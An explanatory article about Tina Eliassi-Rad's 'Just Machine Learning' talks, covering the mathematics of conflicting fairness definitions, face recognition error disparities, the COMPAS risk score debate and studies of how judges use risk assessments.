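# Tina Eliassi-Rad's "Just Machine Learning" talks on fairness and the harms of machine learning

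## What the talks are, where they were given and how they were received

"Just Machine Learning" is a series of talks about fairness and the social harms of machine learning that the computer scientist Tina Eliassi-Rad has given since about 2017. Eliassi-Rad is a professor at Northeastern University in Boston, where she belongs to the Network Science Institute, and an external professor at the Santa Fe Institute, a New Mexico centre for research on complex systems. She works on data mining (finding patterns in large collections of data) and network science (the study of how people, machines or other things connect to one another). According to her biography in *Just Machine Learning* (2024), the University of Toronto's notice for one of the talks, the applications of her work include web search, fraud detection and mobile advertising, and governments and companies run systems that contain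 her algorithms.

The "just" in the title can mean "fair", which raises the question of whether a program that learns from data can be just. It can also mean "merely", which raises doubt about whether there is ever only machine learning, apart from the banks, courts and governments that use it. In her abstract for *Just Machine Learning* (2018), a talk at TU Dortmund in Germany, Eliassi-Rad asked whether there is such a thing as just machine learning and, if there is, whether it can exist in an unjust world. The second question is more awkward for an engineer, because a lender's program might treat every applicant by the same rule and still learn from the loan records of a society with unequal wages and inheritances.

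### The basic concepts

A machine learning program works out its rules from examples, rather than following rules that a programmer wrote. The slides for Eliassi-Rad's *Just Machine Learning* trace the term "machine learning" to Arthur Samuel, who coined it in 1959 and wrote a program that played checkers. She takes her definition from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, under which a program learns if more experience, meaning the data it learns from, makes it better at a task, as scored by a chosen performance measure. The definition leaves people to choose the task, the data and the measure, and a program can learn very well in Mitchell's sense while doing something unjust.

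Eliassi-Rad's recurring example is a loan, where Jack's risk of defaulting is 8 and Jill's is 2. Each number is a risk score, an estimate of how likely a person is to do or suffer something. The abstracts give no scale, but a higher number means more risk. The task is to estimate the risk of default, the experience might be a bank's records of earlier borrowers, and the performance measure might be the share of predictions that turned out right. The bank must pick a cut-off to turn these scores into decisions. If it refuses everyone above 5, Jill gets her loan and Jack does not.

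If Jack would have repaid, he is a false positive, a person the system flags although the predicted outcome does not occur. "Positive" is bad news here, as it often is with a medical test. An invented example shows how the most common measures differ. Of 100 applicants, 20 would default, so the base rate, the share for whom the outcome actually occurs, is 20%. The program flags 25 people, of whom 15 would default and 10 would repay. Its precision, the share of flagged people who would default, is 15 out of 25, or 60%. Its true positive rate, the share of eventual defaulters it flags, is 15 out of 20, or 75%. Its false positive rate, the share of people it flags among those who would have repaid, is 10 out of 80, or 12.5%. The program classifies 85 applicants correctly, so a bank could truthfully advertise 85% accuracy while turning away ten people who would have repaid. The bank may never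 find out about those ten, because it never lent them the money.

To assess fairness, one calculates these figures separately for different groups. A sensitive attribute is a trait, such as race or gender, on which decisions should not unfairly depend. Deleting it from the data may not help much, because other facts, such as zip code in Eliassi-Rad's example, can act as proxies for it. According to her slides, computer scientists define fairness in terms of probability, usually as some form of parity, meaning that a chosen rate is equal across groups. She also warns that a person's sensitive attribute is often unknown, badly defined or guessed, and that the other measurements in a person's record are biased too. These problems limit how reliable an audit of parity can be.

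### The talks from 2017 to 2024

That set of slides is the earliest evidence of the series. The slides cite an October 2017 issue of the journal *Science*, and the web address on the title slide ends in "safra17", so they date from the last months of 2017. The name "safra" suggests that the talk was given at the Edmond J. Safra Center for Ethics at Harvard, but the venue is unconfirmed.

| Date | Venue | Audience | Main argument |
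|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2017 | Unconfirmed, possibly Harvard's Safra Center | Unknown | Attractive definitions of fairness conflict |
| 5 June 2018 | TU Dortmund | University researchers | Justice is broader than the fairness of risk scores |
| 26 April 2019 | New York University, bioethics workshop | AI researchers, philosophers, bioethicists | Programme gives the title only |
| 20 June 2019 | University of Turin | Computer scientists | As at Dortmund |
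| 14 November 2019 | Michigan Institute for Data Science, Ann Arbor | Symposium audience | Task, experience and performance measure each raise problems |
| Undated | Santa Fe Institute, research seminar | Researchers, with an online stream | As in Ann Arbor |
| 23 April 2020 | University of Georgia, online | Philosophy and AI, open to the public | As in Ann Arbor, stressing life-altering decisions |
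| 22 January 2024 | University of Toronto | Data science and AI engineering | Machine learning belongs to larger social systems |
| 4 June 2024 | Lensic Performing Arts Center, Santa Fe | General public | Generative AI unsettles knowledge and lacks oversight |

The title stayed the same for seven years while most of the content under it changed. At Dortmund, Eliassi-Rad complained that most papers on fairness treat the problem as one of estimating a risk score. She cited a proof that three desirable fairness properties cannot in general hold together when base rates differ, and said that she took a broader view of fairness. She did not explain that view in the abstract, where she promised only a different framing and some preliminary results. A year later, her Turin abstract for *Just Machine Learning* (2019) repeated the two questions and the promise almost unchanged, but with the word "fair"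 in quotation marks.

Eliassi-Rad's abstract for her November talk in Ann Arbor, *Just Machine Learning* (2019), gave some of the promised detail. She used Mitchell's three parts to organise her criticisms. On the task, she objected that people who use risk scores mostly seem to want efficiency, and that the scores help them get it without making their decisions any fairer. She proposed instead giving the human decision-maker more context. On experience, she used the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini's phrase "under-sampled majority" for the many people who are not white men and are under-represented in training data. On performance measures, she offered a null model, a baseline for what data would look like without favouritism or prejudice. The abstract leaves out the two questions from Dortmund. She hedged her claim about efficiency with "seem", and the abstract names no study of decision-makers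 to support it.

Eliassi-Rad's undated seminar at the Santa Fe Institute, which Cris Moore hosted, had the same abstract word for word, so she probably gave it at about the same time. She changed the abstract of *Just Machine Learning* slightly for the University of Georgia's philosophers. That version replaced the general topic of fairness with "life-altering situations" such as pretrial decisions and loan approvals, and it called fairness one of several "normative qualities" that risk scoring neglects.

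The next talk with a public announcement came nearly four years later and had a broader subject. The University of Toronto's *Data Sciences Speaker Series* (2024) announced that Eliassi-Rad would argue that AI ethics should study complex systems, in which many interacting parts produce behaviour that no part shows alone. She would ask her listeners to take off their "optimization blinders" and stop treating maximising expected utility as the only goal. Her examples would be misinformation in democracies, the difficulty of giving people equal access to information, and possibly school admissions. The announcement no longer mentions Jack and Jill or the parities.

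The Santa Fe Institute's *Just Machine Learning* (2024) advertised a public lecture in June about tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini, which people treat as experts although, according to the announcement, they have no expertise in any field. The announcement said these tools increase "epistemic instability", Eliassi-Rad's term for a condition in which what people think they know is easily changed. It called for oversight, accountability and a digitally savvy public, whereas in 2019 Eliassi-Rad had wanted a better task for the program and a better yardstick for the data.

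The Toronto announcement does not mention generative AI, and Eliassi-Rad was already describing AI as embedded in broader complex systems in a statement in the Santa Fe Institute's *Tina Eliassi-Rad awarded Lagrange Prize* (2023), so OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may not explain the change. A hint of the idea appears even in the 2017 slides, which list three sources of bias that Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished in 1996: bias that already exists in society, bias from technical constraints, and "emergent" bias, which comes from the context in which people use a system. Parity measures do little to address emergent bias, which the later talks are largely about.

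### The public record and its limits

Most of the public material about the talks is advance publicity. An abstract gives the argument a speaker planned to make some weeks ahead, and those plans could be loose. In the Toronto notice, for example, school admissions was a topic Eliassi-Rad would "potentially" touch on. She may well have discussed parity in 2024 or generative AI's predecessors in 2018 without any announcement mentioning it.

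Some of the talks were recorded. Class Central's *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a course-directory entry, points to a Santa Fe Institute video whose listed subject matches the seminar, and the institute also planned to stream and record the 2024 lecture. NYU's *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare* lists a fifty-minute slot for her at the New York workshop. A reposting site lists a half-hour video called *just machine learning* beside other talks from that workshop, so it is probably the same talk. There seem to be no written transcripts, which makes it hard to check how she answered questions.

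The list of dates is also unlikely to be complete. According to her biographies, Eliassi-Rad had given more than 180 invited talks on all subjects by June 2019 and more than 250 by January 2024, but public notices under this title exist for only a handful of the talks between those dates. The Santa Fe lecture appears to be the latest one announced. "Just Machine Learning" is also the name of a research programme that Eliassi-Rad's website lists as current, with the motto that machine learning systems "are not islands".

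### Reception

The hosts included computer science departments, a philosophy department and a theatre that offered free tickets. The NYU Center for Bioethics' *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Healthcare* (2019) listed Eliassi-Rad with philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers who were to discuss bias, explanation and privacy in medicine. This range suggests that the subject interested people well outside computer science. The invitations are weak evidence that her arguments are right, because organisers choose speakers before they hear the talk, and the host in Santa Fe was an institute where she already held a post.

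Usama Fayyad's podcast *Legends of Data & AI* has an episode with the same title as the talks, *Just Machine Learning*, which covers how the project began and what it is trying to do. The physicist Sean Carroll interviewed Eliassi-Rad at greater length on the Mindscape podcast about data, human values and the political dangers of systems that are not always guided by truth. The Network Science Institute's *Tina Eliassi-Rad on AI, Networks, and Epistemic Instability* (2025) dates that episode, which has the same title, to 13 January 2025. The interview overlaps with the 2024 talks in subject, but it is not a record of what she told audiences in Toronto or Santa Fe. A 2020 panel on ethics and AI at the Helix Center was also a separate event, with its own title and John Rawls's theory of justice as its starting point.

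Eliassi-Rad's honours are for her work as a whole. In 2021 she appeared on a list of 100 Brilliant Women in AI Ethics, a subject close to that of the talks. In 2023 she won the Lagrange Prize for her contributions to computer science, artificial intelligence and network science. Fondazione CRT, which established the prize, describes it in *Lagrange Prize 2023* (2023) as the highest international award for complex systems science. Alessandro Vespignani, president of the ISI Foundation, which coordinates the prize and had made her a fellow in 2019, also praised her for making people reflect on the ethics of algorithms. This is praise for the questions she asks, not necessarily an endorsement of any particular answer.

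There are few, if any, published reviews of the talks, rebuttals or accounts of audience questions. Local coverage of the 2024 lecture in the Los Alamos Daily Post, *Santa Fe Institute To Host Community Lecture 'Just Machine Learning'* (2024), reprinted the institute's announcement before the event. Invited talks seldom get reviews, so the lack of them counts neither for nor against these talks. A test of Eliassi-Rad's arguments has to start with the research they rest on, above all the 2016 proof by Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, which she cited at Dortmund, Turin, Ann Arbor and Georgia.

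## What the mathematics of fairness shows

Eliassi-Rad's doubts about risk scores rest partly on a theorem, which her 2017 slides illustrate with a program that predicts whether patients have cancer. Eliassi-Rad writes Y for the true outcome (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer) and C for the program's prediction, which is also 1 or 0. She divides the patients into two groups, a and b. Pr_a(Y=1 | C=1) then means the probability that a patient in group a has cancer, given that the program predicts it. The slides define three parities:

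- Precision parity: the program's cancer predictions are right equally often in both groups, or Pr_a(Y=1 | C=1) = Pr_b(Y=1 | C=1).
- True positive parity: the program detects the same share of cancer patients in both groups, or Pr_a(C=1 | Y=1) = Pr_b(C=1 | Y=1).
- False positive parity: the program gives false alarms to the same share of healthy patients in both groups, or Pr_a(C=1 | Y=0) = Pr_b(C=1 | Y=0).

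A doctor wants a positive result to be equally likely to be correct for patients in either group, which is precision parity. A sick patient wants the same chance of detection as sick people in the other group, and a healthy patient wants no greater risk of a false alarm than healthy people in the other group.

According to the theorem on the slides, an imperfect program cannot achieve all three parities when base rates differ. Eliassi-Rad sums this up by saying that you can't have your cake and eat it too. She credits the result to two papers from 2016, which prove slightly different things.

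### The theorem for scores

In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan studied probability scores rather than yes-or-no predictions. Calibration within groups requires scores to match the actual rate of the outcome in each group. If a test gives some women a score of 0.3, then 30% of those women should have the disease, and the same should hold for men. Balance for the positive class requires people who have the disease to get the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class requires the same for people who do not have it. They proved that a scoring method can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

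The core of the proof is short. Take a group in which a share p of people have the disease. Let y be the average score of the people who have it and x the average score of those who do not. Calibration forces the scores in the group to add up to the number of people with the disease, so the average score over the whole group must be p:

(1 − p)x + py = p

This rearranges to x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups, but p/(1 − p) differs if the base rates differ. The equation can then hold for both groups only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction. Suppose half of one group and a fifth of the other have the disease, and sick people have an average score of 0.7 in both. Healthy people must then have an average score of 0.3 in the first group and 0.075 in the second, even if nobody involved is prejudiced.

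The proof applies to any method of scoring risk, including a loan officer's estimates by hand, so a bank could not avoid the conflict by going back to human judgement.

### The theorem for yes-or-no predictions

The version on the slides is closer to the work of Alexandra Chouldechova, a statistician who examined COMPAS, a score some American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2016) uses an identity that links the base rate to a program's precision and error rates.

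Suppose a program assesses N people, and the predicted outcome occurs for a share p of them. If TPR is the true positive rate, the program correctly flags TPR × pN people. Its precision, written PPV for "positive predictive value", determines how many false positives come with them. At a precision of 80%, for instance, there is one false positive for every four correct flags, and in general there are (1 − PPV)/PPV for each correct flag. Dividing the false positives by the (1 − p)N people for whom the outcome does not occur gives the false positive rate, FPR:

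FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same precision and true positive rate, only the base rate can differ on the right-hand side. When it does, the false positive rates differ too.

The 2016 paper treats calibration as if it guaranteed equal precision. Chouldechova distinguished the two in a February 2017 revision, *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, because a calibrated score can have unequal precision once someone applies a cut-off. People above the cut-off may score far above it in one group and only just above it in the other. Precision parity, as the slides define it, is therefore a different condition from calibration within groups.

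An invented example shows the conflict. A bank assesses two groups of 100 loan applicants each. In the first group 50 would default, and in the second 20 would.

| Group and policy | Would default | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Second group, same error rates | 20 | 16 | 16 | 50% | 80% | 20% |
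| Second group, same precision | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% | 5% |

With the same error rates in both groups, 80% of flagged applicants in the first group would default, compared with 50% in the second. A loan officer who knew this would have a reason to take flags less seriously in the second group. To raise precision in that group to 80% without catching fewer defaulters, the bank has to cut wrongly flagged applicants from 16 to 4. Applicants who would have repaid are then four times as likely to be wrongly flagged in the first group as in the second.

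The bank could instead lower its precision in the first group to 50%. If it still caught 80% of defaulters, it would wrongly flag 40 of the 50 people who would have repaid. That is a false positive rate of 80%, again four times the second group's 20%. When both groups have the same precision and true positive rate, the ratio of their false positive rates always equals the ratio of their odds of default, which here are 50 to 50 and 20 to 80. The bank also cannot keep precision at 80% and the false positive rate at 20% in both groups. It would wrongly flag 16 people in the second group, so it would have to correctly flag 64 defaulters to reach 80% precision, and that group has only 20.

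Chouldechova also calculated how the gap affects people. If everyone who is flagged receives the same extra penalty, the average extra penalty for blameless people differs between the two groups by that penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. Suppose the bank charges flagged applicants an extra $1,000 instead of refusing them. At false positive rates of 20% and 5%, reliable borrowers pay an average of $200 extra in the first group and $50 in the second.

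For the conflict to hold, the slide's wording needs one further condition, that precision lies strictly between 0 and 1. Chouldechova attached that condition to her identity in 2016. On the slide, a program is imperfect if its predictions sometimes differ from the outcomes. A program could flag 40 of the first group's 50 defaulters, 16 of the second group's 20, and nobody else. It misses 14 defaulters, so it is imperfect, but in both groups its precision is 100%, its true positive rate 80% and its false positive rate zero. All three parities hold although the base rates differ, because (1 − PPV)/PPV in the identity is zero and the base rate therefore has no effect.

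The theorem about scores also applies to the cautious program, because calibration covers the people the program doesn't flag. Of these, 10 out of 60 would default in the first group and only 4 out of 84 in the second. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, also considered the reliability of both positive and negative predictions, and found exceptions only for perfect predictors and trivial ones that give everyone the same answer. The omission on the slide probably matters little in practice, since few lenders can avoid false positives altogether.

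### Living with the theorem

*What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?* describes several kinds of response to these results, including technical relaxations of the definitions and arguments for prioritizing some measures over others.

The obvious way to relax these conditions is to accept rates that are nearly equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that as the permitted gaps shrink towards zero, a method can meet their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But their proof does not settle what is possible at a tolerance of, say, 5%. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) found that a 5% margin allowed many possible models with near-parity in precision, the false positive rate and the share of true cases missed, when base rates differed by up to 10% and in some cases up to 20%. One of their examples is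 predicting which American students will graduate, where the base rates for minority and majority students differ by roughly 10%.

The identity helps to explain this. Suppose the base rates are 50% and 40%, and that precision is 85% and the true positive rate 70% in both groups. The false positive rates are then about 12% and 8%, within five percentage points of each other. People in the first group who would have repaid are still one and a half times as likely to be wrongly refused as those in the second, so someone has to judge whether that margin is acceptable. Bell and colleagues advise setting the margin in advance, after consulting stakeholders and subject experts. Their work answers the theorem well for people who must build such a system. It does not address Eliassi-Rad's broader question, because a lender could stay within the margin while relying on incomes that discrimination had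 lowered.

The philosopher Brian Hedden doubts that fairness requires the parities at all. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, he imagines giving each person a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then sending people at random to one of two rooms. A program uses the label as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 0.5. Room A has 12 people with coins labelled 0.75 and 8 with coins labelled 0.125. Room B has 10 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 10 with coins labelled 0.4.

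If the coins land exactly in proportion to their labels, ten people in each room get heads. The base rates are equal, so the theorem does not apply, but all three parities on Eliassi-Rad's slides still fail. Precision is 75% in room A and 60% in room B, the true positive rates are 90% and 60%, and the false positive rates are 30% and 40%. The program does not take the rooms into account, and no other program could be expected to predict better. It makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are closer to 50-50. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair program can violate these parities, so they are not necessary for fairness. Of the eleven statistical criteria he considers, he rejects all but calibration within groups.

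Hedden admits that a room is not much like a race. Rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land, whereas race affects the incomes and records that a lender uses to make predictions. He replies that one counterexample is enough to refute a supposed necessary condition. That is true if the condition is meant to cover every possible way of grouping people, but a defender of parity could restrict it to groups that have suffered discrimination, and the coin example would not refute that version. Hedden also accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of a problem, such as a program using a proxy for group membership.

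Hedden faces a dilemma of his own when the coins have no labels. Suppose we know only that everyone in room A has a coin with a 10% chance of heads and everyone in room B has one with a 30% chance. A program can then be calibrated only if it uses people's rooms to predict. It therefore cannot be both calibrated and blind to group membership, and Hedden would rather give up blindness.

His argument bears on whether machine learning can be just in an unjust world. He points out that when using a program has unjust effects, the fault may lie in the background conditions of society or in how people act on the predictions. The best response might then be to leave the program alone and reform criminal justice, change the tax code or use different cut-offs for different groups.

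### Changing the data or the goal

Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025), in *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, try to remove the injustice from the data instead. They imagine a world in which an attribute such as race has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome. Base rates in that world are equal, so the parities can hold at the same time. To approximate it, they alter real records. One method replaces a person's value with the value at the same rank in the other group, so a Black applicant whose debt ratio is at the 30th percentile among Black applicants is given the debt ratio at the 30th percentile among white applicants.

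They tested this on 83,808 mortgage applications from Wisconsin in 2022. Lenders had approved 67.9% of white applicants and 48.6% of Black applicants. On a scale where 1 means no difference between the groups, a model trained on the original records scored 0.84 for false positive rates, 0.82 for the share of true cases missed and 0.89 for precision. When the records were altered by either of two methods, every score was at least 0.975. The model's ability to rank applicants barely changed, from 0.716 to about 0.712 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

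This does not contradict the theorem, because equal base rates are one of its exceptions. Leininger and colleagues altered both the training and test data, so they showed near-parity in corrected Wisconsin data, which is easier than achieving it among the actual applicants. They predicted whether a lender would approve an application, so the experiment cannot show who would have repaid. They also had to assume a diagram of what causes what, and they treated every effect of race on the outcome as unjust, though they acknowledge that people may consider some effects legitimate in other cases. They address Eliassi-Rad's question more directly than Bell and colleagues do, because their method requires the modeller to say what a just world would look like, although it cannot establish whether that description is right.

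*Null importance* (2026) restates several definitions of fairness as requirements that a protected attribute have zero importance, in a statistical, local or causal sense. This common notation makes the definitions easier to compare, but it cannot resolve conflicts between them.

In *Algorithmic Bias and Racial Inequality*, Kasy (2024) argues that most definitions of algorithmic fairness treat bias as a deviation from profit maximisation, and so encode the decision-maker's interests and neglect those of disadvantaged groups. Under such a definition, a bank that maximised profit without error would be unbiased however unequal its lending was. Kasy's objection is about justice and does not depend on the impossibility theorems.

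### A null model for prejudice

The parities compare a program's predictions with what happened. For her 2019 talk in Ann Arbor, Eliassi-Rad promised a null model that would instead measure favouritism and prejudice in the data themselves, as deviations from a fair baseline. The talk's abstract gives no formula, and she does not appear to have published the model, so its merits are hard to judge.

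A simple calculation can illustrate the general idea, although it is not her method. A bank receives applications from two groups of 50 people and approves 40 of the 100. If group membership made no difference, one would expect about 20 approvals in each group, but the bank approves 28 people from the first and 12 from the second. Drawing 40 names at random would give a split at least that uneven only about twice in a thousand tries, so chance is a poor explanation.

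Differences in income, rather than prejudice, could also explain the gap. Suppose that 35 people in the first group and 15 in the second have incomes above the bank's minimum, and that the bank approves 80% of qualified people in each group. It would then approve 28 people in the first group and 12 in the second. These numbers would not deviate from a null model that took income into account. An even split can also mislead. If 25 people in the first group and 40 in the second were qualified, 20 approvals each would mean that the bank had approved 80% of qualified people in the first group but only 50% in the second.

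Whether to take income into account is a moral question as well as a statistical one. If past discrimination lowered the second group's incomes, adjusting for income hides part of the injustice. Not adjusting may mean blaming the bank for inequalities it did not create. Narayanan (2022), in *The limits of the quantitative approach to discrimination*, argues that what counts as evidence of discrimination is a subjective choice, and the choice of null model is an example. The totals alone also cannot show whether the bank favoured the first group or was prejudiced against the second, because with 40 loans to give out, eight more than expected for one group must mean eight fewer for the other.

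### Which goal to choose

Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not recommend one definition of fairness over another. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one". A hospital and a bank could have identical tables of predictions and outcomes and still have good reason to choose different definitions. If a false alarm leads only to a harmless second scan, the hospital may care most about detecting disease equally well in both groups. A bank that refuses everyone it flags may have more reason to equalise false positive rates, because its false positives deny loans to people who would have repaid them. The proof shows that neither can have every parity when base rates differ and precision lies strictly between 0 and 1, but deciding which parity to give up requires judging how much each kind of mistake harms people and who ought to bear the harm.

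## Who bears the errors of deployed systems, and who answers for them

The theorems show that some inequality in errors is unavoidable, but finding out how large it is and whom it hurts requires counting the mistakes of real systems. In her 2019 abstract for Ann Arbor, Eliassi-Rad wrote that problems with experience had received the most attention. She argued that gaps in the training data harm the under-sampled majority when people use the resulting programs to help make decisions. Her example was face recognition, which performed poorly on dark-skinned people.

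### Face recognition

In *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, chosen to balance the test set by gender and skin type. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but according to MIT News, they misclassified 20.8%, 34.5% and 34.7% of the darker-skinned women. For women with the darkest skin, two of the programs had error rates above 46%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

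Older test sets could hide such failures. Buolamwini and Gebru examined two for *Gender Shades*, and lighter-skinned people made up 79.6% of one and 86.2% of the other. Suppose a program is wrong about 35% of one group and 1% of everyone else. If that group makes up a tenth of the test set, the overall error rate is only 4.4%. In Mitchell's terms, this is a fault in the performance measure, not in the experience. Buolamwini and Gebru tested the programs without access to the companies' training data, so they could not tell from the error rates what had caused the gap.

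Guessing gender is also a different task from face recognition, which means deciding whether two photographs show the same person. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests face recognition programs, and in 2019 it reported that most performed unevenly across demographic groups. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) gives results from searches of a gallery, a database of about 350,000 people. A false positive is a match between someone who is not in the gallery and someone who is. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that about 2 in every 1,000 searches for East European women who were not in the gallery produced a false positive. In its examples, the rate was about 38 in 1,000 for West African women and about 400 in 1,000 for East Asian women.

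Part of this gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 East European women and 10,675 West African women. A larger group creates more chances of a false match. NIST roughly corrects for this by dividing each group's false positive rate by the number of women from that group in the gallery. After this correction, two East Asian women are about 60 times as likely to be falsely matched with each other as two East European women, and two West African women are about 50 times as likely. The correction assumes that false matches happen within groups and that the algorithm compares a photograph with every gallery entry in turn, which some algorithms do not do.

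How much false positive rates differ between groups depends heavily on the algorithm. In another of NIST's examples, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. At the other extreme, Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, described a 2023 algorithm that falsely matched two photographs in about 1 in 16,000 comparisons between Polish men aged 20 to 35, and in about 1 in 72 between Nigerian women over 65.

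NIST's explanation partly matches Eliassi-Rad's. It attributes uneven false positives to a lack of diverse training data, and Grother noted that some Chinese algorithms have low false match rates on Chinese faces, which fits that explanation. But NIST also says that developers have not trained their algorithms to equalise false positive rates, which is a fault in the goal rather than the data. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* attributes failures to match two photographs of the same person to problems with photography. Poor lighting underexposes dark skin, and operators may not adjust their cameras for very tall or short people. More diverse training data would not correct the lighting or the camera position.

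Who is harmed by a false match depends on how the system is used. At an airport gate, a false match may let a stowaway board at the airline's expense. At a stadium that checks visitors against a watchlist, almost nobody who walks in is on the list, so false matches mostly hurt bystanders, whom guards may throw out or detain. NIST cites the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose system produced thousands of false matches, according to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency. In December 2023, the commission banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

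### Risk scores in court

Beside Jack and Jill's loans, the 2019 abstract mentions Ed, whose risk of reoffending is 9, and Peter, whose risk is 1. COMPAS, the court score that Chouldechova examined, uses the same kind of scale, from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. As Morgan and Pass (2019), in *Paradoxes in Fair Computer-Aided Decision Making*, restate its best-known finding, 44.85% of Black defendants who did not reoffend had a high-risk score, meaning 5 or more, compared with 23.45% of white defendants. ProPublica's published counts give the wider picture:

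| Outcome | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| High risk, among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (44.9%) | 349 of 1,488 (23.5%) |
| Low risk, among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28.0%) | 461 of 966 (47.7%) |
| Reoffended, among those rated high risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63.0%) | 505 of 854 (59.1%) |

The developer, Northpointe, now called equivant, rejected the charge of racial bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* objects that ProPublica chose statistics that ignore the groups' different base rates. By the company's standard, a high score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and on these figures it roughly did. ProPublica itself had reported that about 60% of high-risk defendants in both groups reoffended. The two sides disagreed about which kind of equality matters, and COMPAS could not have provided both because the groups' base rates differ in these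 counts, at 51% and 39%.

ProPublica also mistakenly kept some reoffenders in its data whose two-year follow-up was incomplete. According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), correcting this lowers the overall reoffending rate from 45.1% to 36.2% but barely changes the false positive rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands. The correction does change precision, which casts doubt on the 60% figure that the two sides had agreed on.

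A defendant with a wrongly high score may spend months in jail or receive a longer sentence. A wrongly low score benefits the defendant, and the harm falls on the victim of the next crime. In Broward County, Black defendants more often received wrongly high scores, and white defendants more often received wrongly low ones. Equal precision helps a judge interpret a score, but it does little for the 805 Black defendants whom COMPAS rated high risk and who did not reoffend.

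### How judges use the scores

These errors hurt defendants only if judges act on the scores. Eliassi-Rad claimed in 2019 that people mostly turn to such scores for efficiency rather than fairness. Kentucky offers one test, because in 2011 it required judges to consider a risk assessment when setting bail. In *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, Megan Stevenson (2018) studied more than a million criminal cases from the state. Judges changed how they set bail after the law, but they released only slightly more defendants, and over time they went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and crimes before trial increased. After allowing for regional trends, Stevenson found that the assessments had no effect on racial disparities in detention.

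In comparisons over time, researchers can mistake other changes for the effect of a law. Imai, Jiang, Greiner and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, avoided that problem with a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that randomised whether the judge saw the Public Safety Assessment in each of 1,891 cases. The assessment scores the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime. In the preliminary data, seeing it made little difference to judges' decisions overall or to racial differences in them. It may have widened the gap between men and women, because judges seemed to become stricter with men rated as risky.

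Both studies support the fairness part of Eliassi-Rad's claim, at least for race. The efficiency part remains untested, because neither study measured how much time judges saved or why they used the scores. The Wisconsin judges mostly made the same decisions they would have made without the assessment, which suggests that they did not rely on it much for any purpose.

A score may also change how people weigh risk against other concerns. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about bail and government loans. In the bail cases, a risk score made participants more sensitive to risk, which increased the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, it made them more cautious, which cut the aid they gave by 8.3%. The participants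 were not judges, and Kentucky's judges gradually returned to their old habits. Still, the experiment suggests a plausible harm that better predictions would not prevent, because a bail judge has to weigh a defendant's liberty as well as the risk.

Equalising a score's error rates would not guarantee equal treatment either. Morgan and Pass proved that either the score treats the groups differently or a rational decision-maker sometimes has reason to, unless base rates are nearly equal or the data allow perfect prediction. In the earlier bank example with equal error rates, a loan officer who refuses anyone with a risk above 60% would reject flagged applicants from the first group but lend to flagged applicants from the second, whose flags are less reliable.

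### Giving the human more context

Eliassi-Rad did not describe in her abstract what context she would give decision-makers in place of a risk score, and she does not appear to have published a more detailed description or a trial. For Ed, the context might include how uncertain his score is, or that he missed an earlier hearing because he had no transport. A judge could use such facts to decide more fairly, or could treat them as new reasons to detain him. It would take a trial like the one in Wisconsin to find out which effect the added context has.

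Other researchers have worked out a different alternative in more detail. *Interventions over Predictions* (2017) proposes using risk assessment to diagnose what drives a person's risk and what might reduce it. This requires causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating whether a "treatment" changes an outcome. A court that expects Ed will probably miss his hearing could use a causal estimate to judge whether a reminder would help him attend. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah (2020), in *Behavioral nudges reduce failure to appear for court*, found that text messages in New York City reduced missed court dates by 21%, and the city did not need risk scores to get that result. Their experiment does not test Eliassi-Rad's proposal, because it gave new information to defendants rather than judges, but it does show that courts can reduce risk as well as estimate it.

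### Who can be sued

By January 2025 Eliassi-Rad was also talking about language models, telling Carroll in *Tina Eliassi-Rad on AI, Networks, and Epistemic Instability* that they are sexist and misogynist. She cited *Challenging Systematic Prejudices* (2024), a report for UNESCO with about twenty authors, including her. The report covers OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2. Llama 2 gave women domestic roles four times as often as it gave them to men. When prompted to complete sentences about gay people, Llama 2 produced negative text about 70% of the time and GPT-2 about 60%.

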